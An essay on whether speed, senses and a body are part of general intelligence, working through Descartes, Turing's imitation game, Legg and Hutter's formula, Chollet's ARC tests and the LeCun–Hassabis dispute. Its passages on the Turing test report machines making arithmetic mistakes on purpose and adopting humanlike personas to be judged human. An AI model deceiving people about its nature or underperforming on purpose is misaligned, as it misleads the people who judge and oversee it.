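# Whether speed, senses and a body are part of general intelligence in humans and AI

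## The question and the ideas it rests on

General intelligence is the ability to reason, learn and solve problems across many different kinds of task. This is a working definition, because the proper one is part of the dispute. In humans, the ability comes with several senses, a body that speaks, gestures and moves, goals, feelings and a certain pace of thought. We will call the whole bundle the human package. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about which parts of the package belong to intelligence and which only accompany it in humans. *Turing cycles*, a philosopher's blog post from February 2026, describes human-level intelligence itself as a "complicated grab bag of abilities". It was hard to tell which parts mattered when people were the only clear case, because the parts nearly always came together, but AI systems have some of them without the others.

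A teacher at a whiteboard explains why there are infinitely many prime numbers. If the list of primes ended, she says, you could multiply them all together and add one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list would leave a remainder of one, so the list must be missing a prime. She slows down at the step students tend to miss, points at it, looks at their faces and explains it again in other words. The whole explanation takes her about three minutes. An AI system given the same request in writing responds with text within seconds, with no voice, face or hands, and a mathematician comparing transcripts of the two explanations would find the same proof in both.

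### How AI systems produce output

The system in this comparison is a language model. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* explains that developers train such a model on vast amounts of text until it can predict the next word in a sequence. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again on the longer text until the answer is complete.

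Engineers measure the speed of this process by latency, the time between the question and the start of the answer, and throughput, the amount of output per second after that. The same model runs faster on newer chips and slower on a machine that many users share, but this doesn't affect the quality of its answers.

A modality is a form of input or output, such as text, sound, images, touch or movement. A multimodal model handles more than one. An AI agent is a model that software connects to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result as new input and chooses again. In late 2026 the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

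### Two arguments for a difference in principle

Two arguments lead from the contrast between the teacher and the machine to a difference between their minds. The speed argument runs:

1. Machines produce output at a different rate from people.
2. A difference in the rate of output is a difference in kind.
3. Therefore human minds and machine minds differ in principle.

The expression argument has the same shape, with bodily expression in place of rate:

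1. People express their thoughts through a body and in several modalities at once, and machines do not.
2. A difference in the form of expression is a difference in kind.
3. Therefore human minds and machine minds differ in principle.

Neither argument is valid as it stands, because the premises are about output and the conclusion is about minds. A letter and a telephone call differ in kind, but the same person, with the same mind, can produce both. So a defender has to add that the rate or form of the output is part of the mind behind it, or at least a reliable guide to what kind of mind it is. The opening premises also describe current machines, while the conclusion covers any machine that anyone could build.

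Published authors tend to be more careful than this. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, come fairly close to the expression argument. They accept that machines exceed people in processing speed and memory, and they list embodiment, meaning a body that senses and acts in the physical world, among the essential ingredients of achievements such as symphonies and scientific theories. On their account, chatbots lack a body and, apparently, awareness. But they describe these as current limitations, which leaves open what would happen if engineers gave chatbots a body.

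### "In principle" and "at present"

Two kinds of thing differ in principle when the difference follows from what they are, and no change of hardware, training or equipment would remove it. A cube and a sphere differ in principle because a cube has corners, and no polishing or resizing will produce a sphere with corners. A text-only language model cannot see the teacher's whiteboard, but this is only a difference at present, because its developers can add image input and train it again.

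An argument about language models may not apply to machines in general. In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in the journal *Nature* that current AI systems already have general intelligence, and philosophers replied in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. One commenter, Will Conner, thought it plausible that any generally intelligent system must form new goals in response to novel situations and pursue them adaptively. If so, Conner wrote, language models are "in principle incapable of attaining general intelligence". That may be true of a language model on its own, but it does not follow for every machine that contains one, because a designer could add a component that sets goals. Whether the resulting system would have general intelligence is a separate question. The two arguments above are about machines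 in general, so their defenders cannot rely on the limits of one design.

### Part, help or sign

A trait can relate to an ability in three ways. It is constitutive if it is part of the ability, as keeping one's balance is part of riding a bicycle. It is enabling if it helps someone gain or use the ability, as a parent's hand on the saddle helps a child learn to ride, though many people learn without one. It is evidential if it is a sign of the ability, as a worn bicycle in the hall is a sign that someone in the house rides.

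Similar distinctions are common in the study of the mind. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can Social Interaction Constitute Social Cognition?*, distinguish contextual, enabling and constitutive roles that interacting with other people can play in understanding them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* (2011) counts thinking as embodied when the body beyond the brain plays "a significant causal or physically constitutive role" in it. This definition covers both the modest claim that the body affects thinking and the much stronger claim that the body is part of thinking. The same entry reports that gesturing helps speakers to process language as well as communicate. On that evidence, the teacher's hand movements play an enabling role, but showing that they are part of her grasp of the proof would take a further argument.

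A trait can also be part of how people picture a thing without being part of the thing itself. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* uses the word "bachelor" to explain this point, which critics of some embodied theories have made. The word means an unmarried man, though people typically picture one who is young and has a busy love life. A human pace and an expressive face are surely part of the typical picture of an intelligent being, but that alone doesn't show whether they are part of intelligence.

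The distinction shows how much defenders of the two arguments have to establish. If speed or bodily expression is only a sign of intelligence, it follows only that people may find it harder to recognise intelligence in a machine that lacks the sign. If the trait is enabling, a machine may get the same help from another source, unless that help has no substitute. The trait would then be necessary for intelligence without being part of it, as oxygen is necessary for human thought. Conner makes this point about goals, saying that the serious claim is that intelligence requires them, which is weaker than saying that it consists in them. Even a constitutive trait divides people from machines in principle only if no machine could have it.

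### Descartes' two tests

The idea that behavior could reveal a difference in kind is much older than computers. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines shaped like animals and people. He thought that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward form of an ape from a real ape, but that a machine in human form would fail two tests.

One of Descartes's two tests concerns language. He granted that a machine could utter words, and even words that fit what someone does to it, such as asking what a person wants when touched in one place and crying out that it is hurt when touched in another. But he thought it could not keep arranging words in new ways to answer the meaning of whatever people say in its presence, as even the dullest human being can. The other test concerns breadth. Machines might do many things as well as people or better, but he argued that they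 would fail at others, because reason is "an universal instrument" while a machine needs a particular arrangement of its organs for each action. He concluded that it was "morally impossible" for a machine to contain enough different organs to act in every situation in life.

When Descartes wrote, "morally impossible" meant impossible for practical purposes, not contradictory. So his test of breadth rests on an estimate of how much a mechanism can hold. His claim about what is impossible in principle comes a little later and rests on a different doctrine, that the rational soul cannot arise from matter and God has to create it expressly. Someone who rejects that doctrine is left with only the estimate, which now looks too low, because language models reply aptly to more or less anything people type to them, as his test of language demanded.

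Descartes had already separated reason from the rest of the human being, and neither speed nor bodily expression matters in his argument. He observed that a clock measures time more exactly than people can, yet nobody credits it with reason. If an animal outdoes us at one task but shows no skill at others, he took this as evidence that it works by mechanism. The organs of speech also matter little. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but can't use them to show that they understand them, while people born deaf and mute invent signs to make themselves understood. He also warned against confusing speech with the natural movements that reveal the passions, since machines can imitate those. He did think that the soul must be closely united with the body to have sensations and appetites like ours, and so to make up "a real man".

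### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known successor to the test of language, now called the Turing test. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaced the question whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and has to say which is which. The machine does well if interrogators guess wrong often enough. Abramson (2011) argues that the resemblance between the two tests is no coincidence, and that both men meant them to be nearly certain tests of thinking and of its inner causes, though they disagreed about what those causes were.

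Turing's test uses typed messages, so the participants' bodies play no part. Turing counted this as an advantage because it draws "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He was choosing what to test, and that choice does not refute the view that thought needs a body. Later authors proposed versions of the test for robots that must also match human perception and movement.

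Speed and accuracy were harder to keep out, since they show in text. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing does not say whether a person or a machine is answering. A person might well be that slow and make that mistake, and a machine in the game would have good reason to imitate such a person. Later in the paper, he considers the objection that arithmetic problems would expose a machine through its "deadly accuracy", and replies that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. Turing also says that a man posing as a machine would do much worse, because his slowness and errors in arithmetic would give him away at once. In these examples, speed and accuracy are evidence of whether a person or a machine is answering, but not evidence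 that the one answering cannot think.

Turing saw that this makes the game unfair to machines, since a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. So he took success in the game to be enough to show thinking but not required for it, as Diane Proudfoot's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2024) stresses. The entry also mentions the objection that success is not enough, because a machine containing only a vast stored table of replies could pass.

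In the paper, Turing asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", rather than whether the computers of 1950 would. He was optimistic because digital computers are universal: given enough storage and a suitable programme, one can carry out any process that another can, "considerations of speed apart". A single machine therefore doesn't need the separate organ for each action that Descartes' estimate assumed. It needs storage, and Turing thought that complaints about the small variety of machine behaviour were really complaints about small storage. Universality removes the obstacle Descartes relied on, but it does not prove that human reasoning is a process a digital computer can carry out.

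It also makes speed look adjustable. Turing estimated that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century, would have run about a hundred times slower than the Manchester computer of Turing's own day, but he regarded the two as in a sense equivalent. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, also commenting at Daily Nous, doubts that speed can be treated this way when the subject is intelligence. Easwaran suggests that it is natural to read Turing as holding that intelligence consists in behaviour well suited to a range of circumstances, which presumably includes being quick enough. A universal machine usually runs much more slowly than the machine it simulates, so it could be much less intelligent. On this reading, speed would be part of what intelligence is, at least up to the pace that the circumstances demand.

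Turing wrote only briefly about the senses and the body. He proposed building a "child machine" and educating it, and admitted that it might have no legs to fetch coal and perhaps no eyes. He wrote that this need not cause much concern, because the example of Helen Keller, the American author who was deaf and blind from infancy, shows that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions "by some means or other". In the terms set out above, he treats a channel of communication as an indispensable help and any particular sense as a replaceable one. Keller's example supports this, but it does not show that a mind could develop with no senses at all, since she learned language through touch and had a body that moved. Turing did not claim to know the best way to educate a machine. At the end of the paper he suggests trying abstract activities such as chess,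 and also giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English as one teaches a child.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the game that Turing described as an experiment. Interrogators chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then judged which was human. When the language model GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, they picked it 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the person. The researchers delayed the AI systems' replies according to message length so that speed would not give them away, and they found that showing too much knowledge could also expose a model. Without the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 36% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026). Benjamin Bergen says there that AI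 already answers many questions faster and more accurately than people do, and that the models won by making the mistakes a person would make. He concludes that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

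## Defining intelligence as the capacity to solve problems

The Turing test rewards humanlikeness, so it is a poor way to find out whether a human pace, or any other human trait, is part of intelligence. Some researchers have instead defined intelligence by the problems a system can solve or learn to solve, regardless of what it is made of or how it communicates. The most abstract of these definitions dates from 2007.

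### Reward across many environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, AI researchers who later held senior posts at Google DeepMind, wanted a single scale of intelligence for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They collected definitions from psychologists and computer scientists and condensed them into one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," which they then expressed mathematically.

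Legg and Hutter's model treats every problem as an exchange of symbols between an agent, which makes choices, and an environment, which responds to them. The environment first sends a perception, which consists of an observation, such as "warm", and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that shows how good the agent's situation is. The agent replies with an action from a finite list, such as left, right, up and down, and the environment sends the next perception. Legg and Hutter use rewards, much as animal trainers use food, because they did not want to assume that every agent understands instructions.

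One of their examples is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up and, if the guess is right, keeps both coins, worth a dollar together. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. The guesses 0, 1 and 2 are the actions, how the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward.

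An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by a weight for that environment and added up over all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent. Formally it is a function that takes the history of the exchange so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a function that takes the history and gives a probability for each possible next perception.
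- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on one fixed universal computer, the reference machine.
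- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

Some weighting is unavoidable because E is infinite, so its members cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, as part of being intelligent. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the next, which would be wrong on an intelligence test.

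Suppose there were only two environments, one with K = 3 and the other with K = 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 3 | 0.125 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| K = 5 | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.131 | 0.106 |

Agent A scores higher than B, although B has the higher unweighted average (0.8 against 0.6), because A does better in the simpler environment, which has four times the weight. If A ran on a computer a thousand times slower, it would receive the same perceptions, choose the same actions and collect the same rewards, so its score would still be 0.131. This is because the formula measures time in turns, and the environment does not change until the agent acts, however long that takes.

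Legg and Hutter say that having the agent and its environment take turns is "not a serious restriction". That is plainly true for chess by post. But a ball keeps moving while the catcher decides what to do, and a measure of intelligence must count real time to represent that difference.

They had considered and rejected definitions that mention limited resources, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, which includes the good use of time. They call such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are a basic fact about the world, they argue, every real agent is already subject to them and the definition need not mention them. If not, someone might one day build enormously powerful machines of a new kind, and it would be odd to call those machines unintelligent because they used so much computation. They add that a rat that learned and solved problems as well as a person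 would not be more intelligent than the person for having a smaller brain. The example is persuasive about size, but it is less clear that it applies to time, since many people would hesitate to call two agents equally intelligent if one needed a minute for each answer and the other needed a century.

Learning from fewer observations is a kind of speed that does raise the score. An agent that notices the biased coins after ten rounds will usually earn more than one that needs a thousand, because the rewards in any environment add up to at most 1 and most of them may be gone before the second agent learns. Legg and Hutter call this being "data efficient". An agent can be data efficient even if it takes a week to make each move.

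The formula leaves out the senses, much as it leaves out clock time. An observation is a symbol, and it can encode a temperature, a camera image, a sentence or pressure on a fingertip. The agent can be "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". On this model, a deaf agent is one whose choices do not depend on the part of the observation that encodes sound. It loses reward only where sound carries useful information. So senses, arms and legs can help an agent score well, but the score does not measure them. Much of the human brain specialises in processing input from the sense organs, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans might therefore do worse than some learning algorithms in other kinds of complex environment. They had no experiments to settle the question.

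Breadth, by contrast, matters a great deal. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would get a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learning program that keeps a table of observations and repeats whichever action has brought the most reward so far would score higher.

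The most obvious objection is that nobody can calculate the score, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, meaning that no program can find it for every string. Legg and Hutter accept this and reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities at all, and this definition is useful even though people can check for many regularities but not all of them. A practical test could use a sample of environments and replace K with a computable measure. The C-Test, a set of letter-series puzzles that José Hernández-Orallo developed and tried out on people, does something similar. Its substitute for K takes into account the running time of the program that generates the puzzle, but not the time the solver takes.

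A second objection is that K depends on the choice of reference machine, since a program that is short in one programming language may be longer in another. Changing the machine shifts K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a few bits can reverse a ranking. If another reference machine swapped the two complexities in the table, A would score 0.056 and B 0.144. Legg and Hutter concede that the order of agents can change in this way and that nobody had found an elegant solution. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weights. These are serious problems for anyone who wants to rank real systems, but changing the weights would not make the measure depend on speed or senses, because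 the environments would still wait for the agent to act and still send it symbols.

### Learning much from little

An agent's performance alone does not show how much help it had. François Chollet, then at Google, centres his criticism of AI research on this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill, either by building the solution into it or by giving it unlimited practice. For example, OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also handle only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

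According to Chollet, nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that would have served for many other things. Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a human but poor evidence in a machine. He compares a program that an engineer writes to solve one kind of problem to the ink and paper that record a proof, because in both cases the intelligence was in the person who found the solution.

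So he defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the tasks depart from that experience. He separates an intelligent system from the skill programs it produces. A program that can learn many board games is an intelligent system, and the finished player it produces for one of them is a skill program. The system trains on some situations, and then the skill program has to deal with new ones by itself. Each task contributes to the system's intelligence roughly as follows:

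skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet measures the last three quantities using the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Priors are the share of a good solution that the system contains at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, also as a share of the solution. Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing given both the initial system and the shortest program that handles every training situation perfectly. He then averages over tasks, giving more weight to tasks that people value more. The full formula also accounts for the chance that training fails.

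If two learners start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, their scores on Chollet's measure depend on how much experience they needed. A learner that needed experience of 0.1 scores (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 2, and one that needed 0.7 scores (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. By this measure, the first is four times as intelligent on that task, although both are equally skilled at it.

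Chollet informally defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills". His formula divides by information rather than time, so two learners who need the same ten examples score equally even if one studies them for a minute and the other for a month. He later lists time, along with energy, computation and risk, among other kinds of efficiency that could be added to the formula for special purposes. He thus treats speed as useful when time is scarce, but not as a necessary part of the definition.

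Situations and responses are strings of binary digits. They could come from the sensors of an animal or robot and go to its muscles or motors, or they could be moves on a chessboard. Chollet considers inborn knowledge of one's own senses and body too specific to be of interest for building human-like intelligence, "unless one seeks to build an artificial human body". A body can still matter, because he ties intelligence to a scope of tasks and thinks it makes no sense to speak of intelligence without specifying a scope. If the scope includes tying shoelaces, a system needs something like fingers. But that requirement comes from the choice of tasks, and a different choice would require different equipment.

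Chollet's quantities rest on algorithmic complexity, so nobody can compute them exactly either, and he expects researchers to use approximations. He does not present his definition as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that efficient learning is everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one way intelligence shows itself. This seems fair. Someone who learned very fast but never managed to reason from what they had learned would be a strange model of intelligence, though on Chollet's measure they would not have acquired much skill either.

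### Games without instructions

Chollet published the definition along with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, and some tasks are secret, so developers cannot simply train for them. The tasks contain no words and require only knowledge that Chollet considers more or less innate in people, for example that objects persist, that agents have goals and that small numbers can be compared.

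Even so, developers found a way to raise their models' skill through training. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a check on Google's model Gemini 3 Deep Think. In its written reasoning, the model used ARC's number code for colours, although the testers had not told it the code or the name of the test. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC material. It also suspects that companies have, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar puzzles that the models need to adapt much less to solve new ones.

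In March 2026 the foundation launched a different kind of test, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The player has to explore, guess what counts as winning, and apply what it has learned to later levels, which combine ideas from earlier ones.

Nothing in these games moves while the player is thinking. The designers chose turns over real time because they wanted the difficulty to lie in reasoning rather than in perception or reflexes. They score a system by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number people need. They do not count reasoning steps, so a system can think for a second or an hour before each move without affecting its score. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that one could also count time, computation, data or risk, and calls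 it an "opinionated decision" to let the number of actions stand for all of them.

People could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. The best AI systems scored under 1% at launch, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The gap closed within months. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in early July, 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later that month, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

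ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the highest scores depend on how the testers connect the model to the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% in an adapted setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long exchanges, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

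Which of the two figures measures the model's intelligence depends on what we count as the model. A person who had to forget everything between moves except a page of notes would also do worse, but few people would say that the person had become less intelligent. If intelligence is the capacity to do things when inputs and outputs are working properly, the adapted figure measures it better. ARC Prize thinks that a truly general system should also manage under the standard conditions, and it now publishes both figures.

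ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games. In the adapted setup, however, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. People would probably still come out ahead if efficiency were measured in dollars instead of actions. The 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 human attempts.

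ARC Prize does not claim that these results amount to general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. The test also doesn't fully match the definition behind it, in which Chollet divides skill by priors and experience together. The number of actions captures the experience a player gains during the game but not what the player already knew, and a language model has already learned from vast amounts of text. The designers try to make this knowledge useless by inventing unfamiliar games, but they don't measure it. The scores therefore show that the best models now learn these games from as few moves as people do, but not that the models needed as little experience as people to gain that ability.

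### Almost all cognitive tasks

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use no formula and start from the common idea of "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", as the philosopher Tim Maudlin quotes them in the comments at Daily Nous. Erika Johnson, who reported on the article for the University of California, explains that they look for breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in those domains, not just passably, so a pocket calculator has depth in arithmetic but no breadth.

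They draw no sharp line between having general intelligence and lacking it. They also reject several requirements that people often set for machines: perfection, mastery of every field, a brain-like design, and abilities beyond those of people. No individual human meets the first two. They always compare machines with a single person, whom everyone would credit with general intelligence on far less evidence than already exists for language models.

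Chen and colleagues arrange the evidence in three tiers. At the first, the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. The second, the expert level, includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, the superhuman level, requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. In February 2026 they judged that the best language models had reached the first two tiers. AI systems have since proved long-open conjectures, which is the kind of evidence the third tier requires, at least in mathematics. On this view, no single test is decisive, and evidence accumulates as it does when people judge one another from conversation and work, without looking inside anyone's head.

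The tiers do not include speed. According to Johnson, the four researchers regard speed, efficiency and profitability as things general intelligence may produce, not as part of its definition. They also leave out bodies and self-chosen goals. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, points out that if controlling one's movements is a core cognitive ability, a mind without a body does not meet the definition they start from. To exclude bodies, they must first decide either that moving is not a cognitive task or that it is one of the few exceptions that "almost all" allows.

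Chen and colleagues directly contradict Chollet on learning. Critics object that children pick up concepts from a few examples while language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery is just as good a player as one who took a single year. Chollet could agree that the two masters are equally skilled and still say that the faster learner is more intelligent. Elisa Freschi, also at Daily Nous, thinks the chess comparison misses how large the difference between children and language models is, and suggests that an infant recognises patterns while a language model relies on the sheer quantity of data.

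The chess example is also about a single skill, and general intelligence covers many. A person who needed ten years to learn each new skill would master perhaps half a dozen in a lifetime, so people can hardly develop broad abilities without learning efficiently. A language model can do so because its developers can train it on thousands of subjects at once, using many machines. This suggests that large-scale training can give machines the breadth that people get from efficient learning. Chen and colleagues can accept that substitute because they care about the resulting breadth, but Chollet cared about the efficiency itself.

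### Three verdicts on one system

A developer could generate billions of simple games and train a system on them until it could play almost any simple game well from the first few moves, even though its training included no language. The system would be highly intelligent by Legg and Hutter's standards, because their formula gives simple environments most of the weight and does not account for an agent's training history. Chollet would suspect that the skill came from the extensive training, and would want to see the system learn something unlike anything in it. Chen and colleagues would reject the system at their first tier because it cannot hold a conversation.

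All three verdicts would stay the same if the system ran at a different speed or used different senses, because none of the definitions includes elapsed time or requires a particular modality. If the system ran at a hundredth of the speed, or had learned the games as musical tones instead of coloured grids, it would still collect the same rewards, need the same amount of experience and fail to converse.

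Suppose the developer then trains the same system on most of the text ever written, and it learns to converse well and solve expert problems in a dozen fields. Chen and colleagues would accept it as generally intelligent. Its score on Legg and Hutter's scale would barely change, because the scale gives almost no weight to environments as complex as giving legal advice or diagnosing a patient. Chollet would count all that text among the system's priors and ask how much new skill it could acquire from there.

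## How general human intelligence is

The definitions above assume that people have general intelligence and that machines might acquire it. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner, denies that people have it. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes his public dispute with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in December 2025, when LeCun was about to leave Meta. If LeCun is right, it makes little sense to ask which human traits belong to general intelligence, because people don't have it.

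LeCun said on a podcast that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because good play means exploring a huge tree of possible moves, and they lack the speed and memory to do it. In his view, human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only because people cannot conceive of most of the problems they would fail at.

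Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but he called brains "extremely general". He argued that, in theory, a system built like the brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He also pointed out that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

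### Counting the possible problems

LeCun had given a mathematical version of his argument in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. It concerns Boolean functions, which are rules that give a yes or a no for every pattern of on-off inputs, such as "yes if at least two inputs are on". Three inputs can form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. Each pattern can be assigned a yes or a no, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Ten inputs can form 1,024 patterns, which makes 2^1024 rules, a number with 309 digits. LeCun put the optic nerve at a million fibres and treated each as one input. The number of rules is then 2 to the power 2^1,000,000, and the brain's visual cortex could compute only a tiny fraction of them.

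The same is true of anything with a finite memory. A device with 1,000 bits of memory has at most 2^1000 settings, so it can follow at most one in 17 million of the rules for ten inputs. A brain stores far more than 1,000 bits, but each extra input doubles the memory needed to store an arbitrary rule. At sixty inputs, an arbitrary rule needs more than a billion billion bits.

LeCun's arithmetic is right, but it applies to computers as much as to brains, so it can't distinguish people from machines. It also counts as failures many rules that could be learned only by heart, and being unable to memorise them doesn't make someone unintelligent. Most of the rules for ten inputs are patternless lists of 1,024 answers. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) cites a standard result which implies that fewer than one in 500,000 such lists has a description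 even 20 bits shorter than the list itself.

LeCun's other example in the interview does have a pattern. He imagined a device that always shuffles the pixels reaching the eye in the same way. No information is lost, but neighbouring points of the scene now reach neurons that are far apart in the visual cortex and not connected to each other. LeCun is sure that the visual cortex could not cope. Even so, a person with a camera and a computer could work out the shuffle by lighting one point at a time and noting where it appears, so people can reason about a problem that their own visual system cannot solve. LeCun said that we are "general to all the things we can imagine", which he considers a very small part of what is possible. But people can imagine shuffled eyesight and superhuman chess, so what they can imagine includes problems they cannot solve unaided.

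### No free lunch

Hassabis's concession about finite systems refers to the no-free-lunch theorems, which are about learning from examples. If every possible rule is equally likely, no learning method predicts new cases better than guessing, so a method that beats chance on some rules must do worse than chance on others.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with a rule that turns each number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and has to say what 0 gives. Most people would answer 0. But about 288 quintillion rules fit the three examples, and equally many of them give each of the 19 possible answers. One of these rules takes the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, which turns 0 into 9. To prefer 0, the learner must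 favour certain rules before seeing any data, which researchers call an inductive bias.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that evolution needs a bias of its own before it can give us the right one. They imagine creatures that each follow a fixed rule and die on the first day it gives a wrong number. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors follow rules that fit those examples. If the original population contained every rule in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will live through a fourth day with a new input, which is no better than chance. Real evolution probably started with a useful bias, because simple arrangements of molecules compute simple functions more often than complicated ones.

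The theorems describe a world where, unlike in ours, almost everything is patternless. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned the correct labels more easily than random ones, although the tables had nothing to do with pictures. The researchers conclude that real problems from very different fields share a lot of structure, so a single flexible learner that favors simple solutions can handle many of them.

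Hassabis can accept both the counting argument and the theorems and still call brains general, because both arguments give every possible rule equal weight. A brain that covers a vanishingly small share of all rules may still cover a large share of the problems that have some pattern to find. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that any claim of general learning ability presupposes some range of tasks. Legg and Hutter's measure meets this requirement by giving simple environments more weight. In everyday language, too, "general" rarely means "unlimited", just as people call a vehicle "all-terrain" even though it can't drive along the seabed.

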